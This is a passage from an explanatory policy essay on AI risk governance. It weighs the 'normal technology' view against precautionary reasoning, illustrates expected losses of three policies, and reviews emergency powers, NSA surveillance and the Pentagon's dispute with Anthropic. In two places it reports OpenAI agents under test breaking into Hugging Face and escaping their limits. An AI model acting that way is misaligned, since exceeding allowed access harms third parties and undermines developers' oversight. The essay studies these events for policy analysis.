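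None of this makes the threat less real, because a warning can have consequences and serve the interests of the person giving it and still be true. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) points out that researchers with no commercial stake are also worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without ties to a company, over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. They could all be wrong, but Anthropic's interest in raising its share price would not explain why.

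The theory usefully separates the claim that a threat is existential from the claim that officials must therefore be free to skip the normal procedures. People tend to make these claims together, but somebody can accept the first and reject the second. Miotti, for example, thinks that superintelligence could end humanity, and asks for a treaty and ordinary legislation. The theory is also useful for examining attempts to play a danger down, which are political acts too. *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026) makes this point about the best-known attempt to talk about AI without alarm.

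### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, uses "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything, but over decades. A new laboratory method has little effect on the world until companies build products with it and people reorganise their work around those products. Electric power took almost 40 years to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

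Their argument about misuse doesn't depend on this slowness. Like Howard, they think no developer can rule out misuse. Their reason is that the harm usually depends on facts the model doesn't have. The same persuasive email may be marketing or the start of a fraud. Spam filters, safer browsers and trained staff stop frauds whoever or whatever wrote the email. Similarly, it is hard to stop a model from ever giving information about germs, but a supplier can refuse to sell dangerous materials to a stranger.

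Narayanan and Kapoor prefer *resilience*, a society's capacity to absorb harm and keep working, to *nonproliferation*, which limits how many people can get powerful AI. Nonproliferation fails all at once if someone leaks a model or finds a cheap way to train one. Their moral objection is that a liberal state shouldn't restrict freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They count estimates of AI risk among these beliefs, because forecasters have no record of similar events to learn from and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They call a catastrophe from misaligned AI "speculative", meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero.

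Much of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would suit Amodei. They want transparency requirements, accident reports, whistleblower protection and early warning systems, which they expect to help whether or not superintelligence ever arrives. They disagree with him about open-weight models and competition. They want powerful AI to be widely available, so that defenders can use it and no company gets too strong, and they admit that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Restricting access might contain such a system but would concentrate power if AI turns out to be a normal technology, and a government has to choose before it knows which will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor call this tension "inescapable", so even two of the most prominent critics of the dilemma accept a trade-off here.

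Kapoor and Narayanan have since become somewhat more flexible. Their 2026 follow-up is a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about jobs but thinks AI's unpredictable new abilities justify extraordinary measures. They answer that a measure is more extraordinary the more it acts on harms that haven't happened yet, burdens people who didn't cause them, and bypasses the normal process of making law. The June order did all three. A law that let regulators block a dangerous model would do only the first two, because a legislature would have debated it. They now regard government evaluations before release as a fairly mild step that could give defenders time to prepare, and concede that restricting access might help in the short run. But they think rivals can match the best models within months, so a government that relied on restrictions would have to keep tightening them.

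### Whether 2026 has refuted the argument

Some of the replies are about the word "normal". In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens thinks the two are probably right about the labour market in 2035 and wrong to treat that as the main question. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) says the only fundamental disagreement left is whether AI will eventually do everything people can. For the choice between security and freedom, though, evidence about where the danger arises and how much time there is to prepare for it is more damaging.

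The 2025 essay located most of the risk in the use of AI rather than in its development. It expected companies to try out a system on unimportant tasks first, notice any bad behaviour, and shut the system down long before giving it real power. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested at OpenAI. They harmed another company before anybody had decided to trust them with anything, and slow adoption by hospitals or banks would not have prevented this. One break-in is far from a catastrophe, and better security at Hugging Face, which advocates of resilience would recommend, might have stopped it. Still, the incident shows that rules on the use of AI products can come too late, and it supports at least some rules for what happens inside the laboratory.

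Time is also a problem, because slow diffusion protects the public from a company's mistakes but, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, an attacker doesn't need to go through slow organisational change. They also say that schools, hospitals and power grids are badly defended, and doubt that the federal government is competent to organise the repairs. If restricting access gives defenders only a few extra months and the repairs take years, neither policy is enough alone. The restriction would then be useful mainly because it shortens the period when attackers are ahead.

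Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a sharp break with the past, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Writing in July, Narayanan took that possibility seriously but wasn't very worried about it. METR's later report on the doubling of speed at Anthropic attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to sell shares to the public. A doubling isn't necessarily the break Narayanan had in mind, and slow hospitals and courts can still limit the effects of faster research. But it is the kind of evidence that should make someone who accepted the argument in 2025 less sure of it now.

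### Whether AI development is inevitable

Much of the pressure to choose between inaction and emergency control comes from the belief that nobody can change how AI develops. If increasingly dangerous systems are inevitable, a government can only tolerate them or clamp down on their users. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticises technology leaders for telling the public both that superintelligence is inevitable and that only they can make it safe.

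The legal scholar David Rubenstein also rejects that inevitability. *The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein, 2026) connects AI safety to the industry's incentives and the role of law, and argues that unless Congress acts, the American states have a political opening and a moral duty to protect their citizens. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Call for State Regulation of AI* quotes his related argument that a decentralised system is "more resilient to regulatory capture and institutional failure". If a company wins over one regulator, there are still others. The federal override that Teachout describes matters because it would leave the industry with a single government to persuade.

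The belief in inevitability is partly right, because each company can truthfully say that its rivals would carry on if it stopped. But a law binding all of them could still work, just as a pollution law can clean up a river that no single factory could clean up alone. Nuclear power is a good precedent. As Narayanan and Kapoor observe, its risks provoked a backlash in many countries that severely limited its use, although the technology worked and governments had good reason to want cheap electricity.

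The comparison also shows a limit of state laws. A country that gives up nuclear power avoids most of the danger from its own reactors, whatever its neighbours decide. But even if California made every company within its reach test its models, someone could still attack the state using a model from abroad.

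## What precautionary reasoning recommends

Governments have to decide what to do about AI before anyone knows how likely a disaster is. The *precautionary principle* is a family of rules that permit or require action against a serious threat despite this kind of uncertainty. Officials and lawyers developed most of these rules for pollution and chemicals, beginning with German environmental policy in the 1970s. People on both sides of the AI debate now reason in the same way, often without naming the principle.

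### The weak form and the strong form

The weak form only rules out using scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. Its best-known wording is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. If the damage could be serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" to put off protective steps that are worth their cost. A government that accepts this may still decide to do nothing because the threat is small or the remedy costs too much.

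The strong form requires action and reverses the burden of proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes the version that around 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists agreed on at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998. Under it, society should take precautions against any activity that threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and those who want to carry on the activity have to prove their case. This version covers far more than the Rio wording because, as the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* points out, the strong form isn't limited to serious or irreversible damage.

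Applied to AI, the weak form means that a legislature can't reject a testing law merely because experts disagree about the chance of catastrophe. The strong form means that a company can't train a powerful model until it has shown that the model will be safe. Miotti's 2023 plan included such a rule for medium-sized systems. Since nobody yet knows how to prove that a powerful system is safe, the strong form would in practice stop companies from training one.

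People tend to forget that the Wingspread text also requires those who apply the principle to do so openly and democratically, and to examine the full range of alternatives. Somebody who considers only emergency control and inaction, then invokes the principle to justify emergency control, hasn't followed it. *The precautionary principle*, a philosophical article subtitled "a new approach to public decision-making?", treats examining the alternatives as the main point. On this view, the principle is mostly advice on how to set up a decision, by comparing each act with the feasible alternatives and including the outcomes that scientists are unsure about.

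### Why the strong form forbids every option

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the most influential objection to the strong form in his article *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), and developed it at book length in *Laws of Fear* (2005). The article argues that the principle "leads in no direction at all". Every option in a difficult case carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a rule against taking unproven risks forbids all of them. For example, strict testing of medicines keeps some harmful drugs off the market, but patients die while they wait for the good ones. A regulator who had to prove a policy harmless could adopt neither strict nor lax testing.

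AI policy has the same problem. If a government applies the strong form to AI catastrophe, it must stop developers who can't prove that their next model is safe, even if that requires monitoring everyone. But the strong form, applied to the risk of lasting authoritarian rule, forbids building the monitoring system, because officials can't prove that nobody will ever misuse it. It also forbids limited standing rules, because they leave some risk of catastrophe and create a regulator whose powers someone could abuse.

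The principle seems to give clear advice only when people consider just one of the two dangers. For example, Thiel's warning about a world state has the form of a precautionary argument (the harm would be irreversible, so people should avoid even the first steps towards it), though he probably wouldn't call himself a supporter of the precautionary principle. Bostrom focuses on the opposite danger in his argument about the vulnerable world, although he at least lists the risks of the remedy.

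Sunstein traces this narrow view to habits of mind that psychologists have studied. People dislike a loss much more than they like an equal gain, so they notice the harm a new technology might do more easily than the illnesses it might cure. They also judge a danger by how readily an example comes to mind. The outages of 2026, for instance, added to the fear of AI although they weren't a cyberattack. People often react to how terrible an outcome would be without asking how likely it is. Opponents of AI rules can do this as easily as supporters, for example when a proposed inspection makes them fear a dictatorship.

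Sunstein also describes "system neglect", the failure to consider how a measure affects the whole system. The June order against Anthropic, which also cut off people who were repairing software, is a plausible example.

None of these habits proves that a particular fear is mistaken. Sunstein cites a collection of cases in which governments reacted too slowly to real dangers, including asbestos, and he thinks it makes sense to spend money to guard against a small chance of disaster. He objects to a rule that requires people to be careful without specifying which danger to be careful about.

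### What happened when governments applied the principle to terrorism

Governments have already tried strong precaution in security policy, and *Precaution Against Terrorism* (Stern and Wiener, 2006) examines the results. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration adopted a strategy of striking possible enemies before they posed an imminent threat. President Bush warned in 2002 that a country that waited for threats to "fully materialize" would have waited too long. In the same year, the European Union's environment commissioner said that people who smell smoke don't wait until the house is burning down. Both statements use the same logic, yet many of the people who wanted proof before acting on climate change did not want to wait for it in Iraq, and vice versa.

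The American and British governments also reversed the burden of proof by requiring Saddam Hussein to show that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, which was close to impossible. If he had handed some over, people would have suspected that he was hiding more, and if he had denied having any, they would have called it stonewalling. An AI company with the same burden would be in a similar position, because a bad test result would confirm the danger and a good one might mean only that the test was too easy.

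Iraq had essentially destroyed its weapons of mass destruction soon after the 1991 Gulf War, so the 2003 invasion was a response to a false positive, a danger that seems serious but turns out to be absent. The war was also far more expensive than its supporters expected. Stern and Wiener compare a prewar study, which forecast $125 billion in costs and 35,000 deaths over some thirty years, with a later one that counted about $268 billion and 32,000 deaths in the first two to three years.

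They also argue, more surprisingly, that the war could have been a mistake even if the weapons had been real. Every precaution brings *countervailing risks*, new dangers that the precaution itself creates. After the invasion, thieves took 380 tons of high explosives that international inspectors had placed under seal. If the same stores had held nerve gas or germs, the war might have let terrorists get them. So a real threat isn't enough to justify a precaution. A precaution can also be justified without proof that the threat is real. A 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 500,000 people is an expected loss of 5,000 lives a year, so a cheap measure that reduced that risk could be well worth taking.

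Stern and Wiener therefore want governments to weigh the reduction in the target risk and any side benefits against the costs and the countervailing risks. The White House already reviews proposed health and environmental rules in roughly this way, and Stern and Wiener recommend a similar office for counterterrorism. They expect defenders of preventive action to object that a review would cause fatal delay. This is a serious objection to reviewing an order that has to take effect within hours, but it has less force against reviewing the plan for such orders in calm times, including who would lose access and how long an order would last.

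A review would also correct for the incentives of the people who judge threats. Stern and Wiener cite the retired Israeli general Shlomo Brom, who thought that intelligence analysts exaggerate threats because they are heroes if a gloomy forecast comes true, and everyone is too relieved to complain if it doesn't. An official who decides whether to release an AI model would have much the same incentive. But company executives, who earn money from a release and share the damage with the rest of the world, are tempted to understate threats.

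The Iraq war is an extreme precedent because nobody can undo an invasion, while a legislature can repeal a testing law that proves pointless. The war is most useful as a warning about emergency control, which resembles it in speed, secrecy and cost. It also shows how too much precaution can lead to too little later. Stern and Wiener worry, perhaps rightly, that after one false alarm other countries will disbelieve the next warning. A government that shut down AI systems over trivial flaws would run the same risk.

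### Attempts to repair the principle

Sunstein wants to keep precaution, but only for cases where it gives usable advice. In the book's chapter *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, he proposes an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. He defends a similar "Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle" in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). For such risks, he thinks regulators might do best to follow *maximin*, which means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

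Maximin is sensible in some situations and absurd in others. A hiker who finds an unfamiliar mushroom should leave it alone, because the most they can lose by doing so is a snack. But somebody who always followed maximin would never cross a road. In a 2006 paper, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, borrowing from John Rawls, set out conditions under which the rule is reasonable. The people deciding must have no reliable probabilities, care little about any gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face outcomes they can't accept under the other options. Gardiner adds that they should consider only realistic outcomes. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster reports that all scholars working on the precautionary principle seem to agree on this last point, since otherwise people could justify any precaution by imagining a disaster.

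The mushroom case meets all of Gardiner's conditions, but AI meets only some. The lack of reliable probabilities is the easiest condition to grant, since estimates of AI risk differ so widely. The condition about gains is doubtful, because someone with an incurable disease cares a great deal whether AI speeds up medical research, and most people care whether they live in a free country or merely survive. Maximin also requires the cautious option to have a tolerable worst case. Leaving the mushroom in the ground is safe, but emergency control could lead to lasting authoritarian rule and could still fail to stop the disaster.

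People can still get a definite answer from maximin by dismissing one of the two dangers as unrealistic. It favours control if they dismiss lasting authoritarian rule, and leaving AI alone if they dismiss AI catastrophe. Maximin then adds nothing, because the answer depends entirely on which danger they dismiss.

*There is no core to precaution*, a 2009 reply to Gardiner, argues that no single decision rule captures what careful people do, and instead offers a few precautionary practices from navigation.

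The philosopher Daniel Steel answers Sunstein's objection more directly. He argues that people who use the principle must specify how bad a harm must be, and how good the evidence for it must be, before a precaution is called for. The precaution must then be proportional, which means passing two tests. The first is consistency, which requires that the same version of the principle not also recommend against the precaution. The second is efficiency, which means preferring, among consistent precautions, the one with lower costs and fewer side effects.

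Suppose the rule is to act against any scientifically plausible way in which civilisation or political freedom could be lost for good. This rule gives a reason for permanent mass monitoring, because AI could plausibly cause such a loss, but also a reason against it, because monitoring could plausibly end political freedom for good. Monitoring therefore fails the consistency test. A law that makes companies report serious accidents probably passes, because it is hard to see how accident reports could produce a dictatorship. A two-week shutdown order that needs a judge's approval might pass too.

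Steel's tests remove the paralysis that Sunstein complained about, and they favour narrow measures over sweeping ones. But a narrow measure can pass the tests and still leave too much of the danger in place. Judging whether it removes enough requires at least rough estimates of how large and how likely the harms are.

### An illustrative comparison of three policies

An *expected loss* is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. The numbers in the following table are only illustrative. A catastrophe counts as a loss of 100 and lasting authoritarian rule as a loss of 80. A policy's direct cost includes money, delayed inventions and the smaller restrictions it imposes on people even if everything goes well.

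| Policy (illustrative figures) | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of lasting authoritarian rule | Direct cost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 5% | 0.5% | 0 | 5.4 |
| Limited rules | 2% | 1% | 1 | 3.8 |
| Emergency control | 1% | 6% | 4 | 9.8 |

For limited rules, 2% of 100 is 2, and 1% of 80 is 0.8. Adding the direct cost of 1 gives 3.8, the lowest loss of the three. Emergency control prevents the most catastrophes but has the highest loss. Even if it removed the risk of catastrophe entirely, its loss would still be 8.8, more than the expected loss from the danger it was meant to prevent.

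The ranking changes if the rules don't work well. If they cut the chance of catastrophe only from 5% to 4.5%, their expected loss is 6.3, compared with 5.4 for inaction. The rules are better than inaction only if they bring the chance of catastrophe below 3.6%.

The result also changes if the danger is much greater. If the chances of catastrophe are 40% under inaction, 25% under limited rules and 5% under emergency control, the losses are 40.4, 26.8 and 13.8, so emergency control is clearly the best choice. Caplan suggested that endless totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, but authoritarian rule would have to be more than 3.4 times as bad as the catastrophe for limited rules to become the better choice.

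With the same costs, the choice between inaction and emergency control would be forced only if limited rules removed less than about 13% of the risk of catastrophe. In the table, limited rules remove 60% of the risk and emergency control removes 80%. If those proportions stay the same whatever the size of the risk, limited rules are the best policy when the chance of catastrophe under inaction is between about 2.3% and 35%. Hinton's 10% and Amodei's 10 to 25% would both fall within this range, although they were estimating somewhat different things. If limited rules remove only 10% of the risk, inaction is the best policy up to a risk of about 10.5%, and emergency control is best above that.

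Maximin can't use any of this information. All three policies leave some chance of catastrophe, so they have the same worst outcome and the rule can't rank them. If we also count the direct costs, it even favours inaction, because a catastrophe after years of expensive rules is slightly worse than one without them.

Many people feel that a calculation like this gives too little weight to the worst case. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for this view. One is *risk-avoidance*, which means giving extra weight to bad outcomes even when their probabilities are known. The other is *ambiguity-aversion*, which means deciding as if the odds were unfavourable when nobody can give precise probabilities.

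The best option depends on whether a government applies this pessimism to both dangers. If it multiplies every chance of catastrophe in the table by ten but leaves the chances of authoritarian rule unchanged, the losses become 50.4 for inaction, 21.8 for limited rules and 18.8 for emergency control, so emergency control is the best option. If it multiplies both columns by ten, the losses are 54, 29 and 62, and emergency control is the worst option. A government therefore can't justify emergency control just by saying that it prefers to be cautious. It also has to explain why it is more cautious about an AI catastrophe than about authoritarian rule.

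A sceptic can object to the whole exercise because nobody knows the probabilities. The Cato Institute's *Terrible Ifs* prefers cost-benefit analysis to precaution but admits that such analysis depends on information about likelihood and size that is often unavailable. *Cost-Benefit Analysis Versus the Precautionary Principle*, a review of Sunstein's book, accepts much of his criticism but argues that his own proposals leave the problems of cost-benefit analysis unsolved. The table is still useful because people who disagree have to say which number they disagree about, and because some conclusions hold for a wide range of numbers. It can't be used to determine how dangerous AI is.

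### Keeping options open

The table treats the decision as one made only once, which leaves out the possibility of learning. In practice, a government can wait, watch and change its mind, provided that nothing irreversible happens first. Sunstein therefore argues for a separate principle that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know its size or likelihood, they should spend something now to keep the ability to prevent it later, much as an investor pays for an option to buy shares at a fixed price.

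Suppose that there is an 80% chance that advanced AI will prove fairly harmless and a 20% chance that it will prove very dangerous, and that researchers will know which in five years. If it is dangerous, the expected loss is 20 without controls and 5 with them. If it is harmless, controls cause a needless loss of 4. A government that imposes controls today has an expected loss of 4.2. One that does nothing today and cannot impose controls later has an expected loss of 4. One that waits five years and can still impose controls if AI proves dangerous has an expected loss of 1. A government should therefore be willing to accept any loss smaller than 3 to keep the ability to wait and then act.

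Barnett makes this kind of argument for inexpensive steps that keep restraint possible. A government might keep this option open by training inspectors, collecting accident reports or tracking where the most powerful chips are. A developer that withholds a model's weights can still publish them a year later, but it can't take them back once they are published.

The example assumes that no disaster happens during the five years and that the researchers' answer comes in time. People who expect AI systems to start improving themselves within a year or two will reject both assumptions and see much less value in waiting.

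Freedom can be lost irreversibly too. A country can put off building a system of mass monitoring, though it may then build it too late, but once it has built one it may never manage to take it down. Bostrom's idea of building such a system in advance and leaving it unused would keep open the option of stopping a sudden attack, but it would also give a future ruler the option of tyranny. A precaution that preserves choices for the public is much better than one that preserves them only for whoever controls the system, which is an argument for funding information and courts before surveillance.

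### How both sides use the principle about AI

Campaigners for strict rules have mostly used the strong form, which puts the burden of proof on developers. In a March 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months, and to develop such systems only once there was confidence that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and asks for a prohibition until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that superintelligence can be built safely.

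The 2025 statement avoids part of Sunstein's objection because it calls for prohibiting only one technology, which doesn't exist yet. But it doesn't compare the risks of enforcing the prohibition with the risks the prohibition would remove. Its supporters could reply that a short statement is no place for such a comparison, but someone has to make it before a government acts.

On the other side, Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argued in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that precautionary rules would slow innovation and discourage people from using AI, and that this would harm economic growth and social progress. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen listed the precautionary principle among the enemies of progress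 and blamed it for holding back nuclear power.

These critics are right, as Sunstein is, that delay harms people. Those harms should be weighed against the benefits of a precaution, which may still be greater. Andreessen's example could also support precaution, since a society that had built reactors without any safety rules might have had more accidents and then an even stronger backlash. Hardly any of this criticism applies to the weak form, because someone who thinks governments should act only on good evidence can still support a law that produces the evidence.

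### What evidence would settle the disagreement

People who prefer different policies may disagree about any of the figures in the table, and some of these disagreements are easier to settle than others. Nobody can measure the chance of an event that has never happened and could happen only once, but researchers can measure some of the steps that would lead to it. These include how often AI systems under test escape their limits, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face, and how often the developers notice in time. If such escapes became rarer while the systems became more capable, that would be evidence against an estimate like 40%. If they became more frequent and harder to stop, someone who now estimates 5% should raise that figure.

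The most useful thing to measure is how much risk limited rules remove, because a fairly small change in that figure decides whether the middle option is worth having. Regulators could publish how many dangerous abilities the required tests found before release, how many of these the companies then fixed, and how soon an equally dangerous model appeared outside the law's reach. If the tests found almost nothing that attackers later used, or if foreign or open-weight models caught up within weeks, the share of risk removed would be closer to 10% than 60%.

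Deciding whether lasting authoritarian rule is worse than a catastrophe requires a value judgment that evidence can't settle. But history provides some evidence about how likely emergency control is to lead to such rule, because many governments have taken emergency powers and there are records of which ones gave them back.

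## Whether emergency powers stay limited and temporary

The dilemma's fourth premise, that emergency control destroys freedom, is false as a general rule. Between 1985 and 2016, at least 137 countries declared a state of emergency, and many of them are still democracies. Emergencies could still make the loss of freedom more likely, and some governments give up emergency powers much more readily than others.

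### What happens to democracies in an emergency

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) used data on sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to become less democratic under a state of emergency. The estimate isn't very stable, since *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019) found a figure of 59% for the same number of countries and the same years.

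A 75% increase in the risk of erosion may still leave the risk in any one year low. If a democracy normally has a 4% chance of eroding in a given year, an emergency would raise it to 7%. Over ten years, though, the chance would be about 34% at the normal rate and 52% if the emergency never ended.

A bigger problem is that leaders who already want to weaken democracy may declare more emergencies. Suppose that 20 of 100 democracies have such leaders, and that each of these 20 democracies has a 20% chance of eroding, compared with 2% for each of the other 80, whether or not there is an emergency. If half of the 20 and a quarter of the 80 declare emergencies, 8% of the democracies with emergencies will erode, compared with about 4.6% of those without. The rate is about 75% higher in democracies with emergencies, even though the emergencies in this example caused no erosion.

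Lührmann and Rooney compare emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. Their 75% figure probably reflects both, but nobody knows in what proportion.

Natural disasters allow a somewhat cleaner test, because a government can't cause an earthquake in order to gain power. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, compared the aftermath of disasters under different emergency constitutions (the parts of a constitution that deal with emergencies). They found that the more a constitution favoured the executive in an emergency, the more people died in a disaster of a given severity. They hadn't expected this, and they think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Basic rights also suffered more where emergencies were easier to declare.

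This finding casts doubt on the assumption that emergency powers at least provide security. But it is a correlation, and countries that give their executives sweeping powers may also have worse hospitals and more corrupt builders. A flood is also a poor model for an AI system copying itself onto other computers, where a few hours might matter much more.

Legal limits have some effect on governments. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) classified 115 of 853 emergency declarations, about 13%, as unconstitutional, and autocratic governments were more likely to make them. Declarations were also more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them, perhaps because governments acting in haste skipped the extra step. *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) reports signs that constitutions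 constrain even military governments that took power in a coup.

According to Constitutional Change's *New article on Emergency Powers*, a country that has had an emergency constitution is very unlikely to get rid of it. A legislature that creates an emergency power over AI should therefore expect the power to outlast the people who asked for it, even if every emergency ends on time.

### Who gave back their Covid powers

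At least 125 governments declared a health emergency during the Covid pandemic, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden that measures democracy, rated the risk that each country's response would damage its democracy. It checked for nine violations, including expanding executive power without a sunset clause and oversight, and considered whether the country was already becoming less democratic. Across 144 countries, governments that violated democratic standards in 2020 did no better, at least as measured by reported Covid deaths.

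Britain is a fairly good example of a government giving powers back. Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in a few days in March 2020 with a two-year limit, and most of its temporary powers expired on schedule. But ministers imposed the lockdowns in England mainly under a public health law from 1984, which is still in force.

In March 2020, Hungary's parliament let the government rule by decree with no end date. That emergency ended in June, but the government declared another in November. In May 2022, it declared a new emergency because of the war in neighbouring Ukraine, so it largely kept its special powers, though the reason for them had changed.

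A government can also end an emergency and keep some of the powers. France declared an emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and renewed it six times. It expired in November 2017, just after parliament had written milder versions of several of the powers into ordinary law, including house searches and restrictions on suspects' movements. If we counted only declared emergencies, this would look like a success. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorism harms democracy mostly by speeding up the growth of the state and corroding politics, and less through emergency powers. The Israel Democracy Institute says India's government used formal emergency powers against some states, but also issued so many presidential orders that they amounted to undeclared rule by decree.

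### Why American emergencies rarely end

The United States shows how a law against permanent emergencies can fail without anyone breaking it. In the early 1970s, Congress discovered that four emergencies were still in force, one of them from the banking crisis of 1933. It passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to keep this from happening again. Under the act, a president who declares an emergency must name the laws he or she intends to use. The emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress is supposed to consider every six months whether to end it sooner.

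At first, Congress could end an emergency by itself. In 1983, the Supreme Court ruled in another case that Congress can't overrule the executive without giving the president a chance to veto. Congress now needs two thirds of both houses to end an emergency that the president wants to keep. Congress also mostly ignored the six-month reviews for decades.

About fifty US national emergencies are in force today. The oldest dates from November 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian assets during the hostage crisis, and presidents have renewed it every year since.

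Most of these emergencies impose sanctions on foreigners, and few Americans notice them. This is evidence that emergencies last, but not that long emergencies always destroy freedom. The risk is that a president could use the same procedure for something much more disputed. In 2019, President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall after Congress had refused most of the money. The Senate voted 59 to 41 to end it and the House agreed, but Trump vetoed the resolution, and the emergency lasted until the next president took office in 2021. In *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy*, Lührmann and Rooney wrote that American democracy was still much more robust than Turkey's, but that the declaration could lead to further decline.

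Courts have been more willing to limit what a president may do in an emergency than to question whether the emergency exists. In 2025, Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the law behind most sanctions, to put tariffs on goods from nearly every country. In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the act doesn't authorise tariffs. By then, importers had been paying the tariffs for about a year, and the ruling didn't settle how they would get their money back.

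The same act is connected to the June order against Anthropic, which was based on export control. Congress let the main export control law lapse in 2001, and President George W. Bush declared an emergency to keep the rules in force. The controls depended on that declaration for 17 years, until Congress passed a new law in 2018. A long emergency can therefore arise without any crisis when a legislature fails to pass ordinary rules.

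### What the telephone records achieved

After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency began collecting records of most Americans' telephone calls. The records covered who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. In 2006 a secret court began supervising the programme and repeatedly approved it. The public learned of it only in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked a court order.

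The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, then examined the classified evidence. In January 2014 it reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, who had sent money to a Somali terrorist group. He wasn't planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway.

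Two of the board's five members disagreed with its call to end the programme. They argued that the programme was legal and that counting foiled plots is too narrow a measure, because the records could also help investigators rule out links between a foreign plot and people in the United States. This is reasonable, but that benefit is much smaller than what officials had claimed in public, when they credited surveillance programmes with helping to stop more than fifty plots.

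Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, after 14 years and only after a leak exposed it. The judges supervising it had heard only the government's side. A narrower replacement cost about $100 million over four years and produced two leads that the FBI didn't already have, and the NSA gave it up in 2019. The case shows that officials can believe in a programme for years without good evidence that it works. It doesn't show that all mass surveillance is useless, and a system designed to catch people building weapons might do better.

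### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The clash between the US government and Anthropic in February 2026 began as a contract dispute (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

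On 24 February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He threatened otherwise to declare it a "supply chain risk", which would exclude it from military work, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply the model without the restrictions. Together, the threats imply that the company is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March, took effect immediately and had no end date.

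Congress put safeguards into the law that Hegseth used. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The secretary must consult officials, state in writing that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available, and notify Congress. Hegseth's letter included that statement, but Judge Rita Lin found nothing in the record about which other measures the Pentagon had considered. The four-page memo that justified the designation was dated three days after Hegseth announced it. A day after the designation, the memo's author emailed Anthropic about a new contract, writing that they were "very close".

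Lin temporarily blocked the measures within about a month and struck them down on 27 August. She ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, had denied it a hearing, and had exceeded the statute, which did not allow Hegseth to bar contractors from all dealings with the company. She left the Pentagon free to buy AI from other suppliers.

Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and challenges to that designation go to a different court, the federal appeals court in Washington. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports that the court refused to suspend it in April. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's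 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. One of the judges, Karen Henderson, later called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at a hearing, Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports. But on 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Henderson dissenting.

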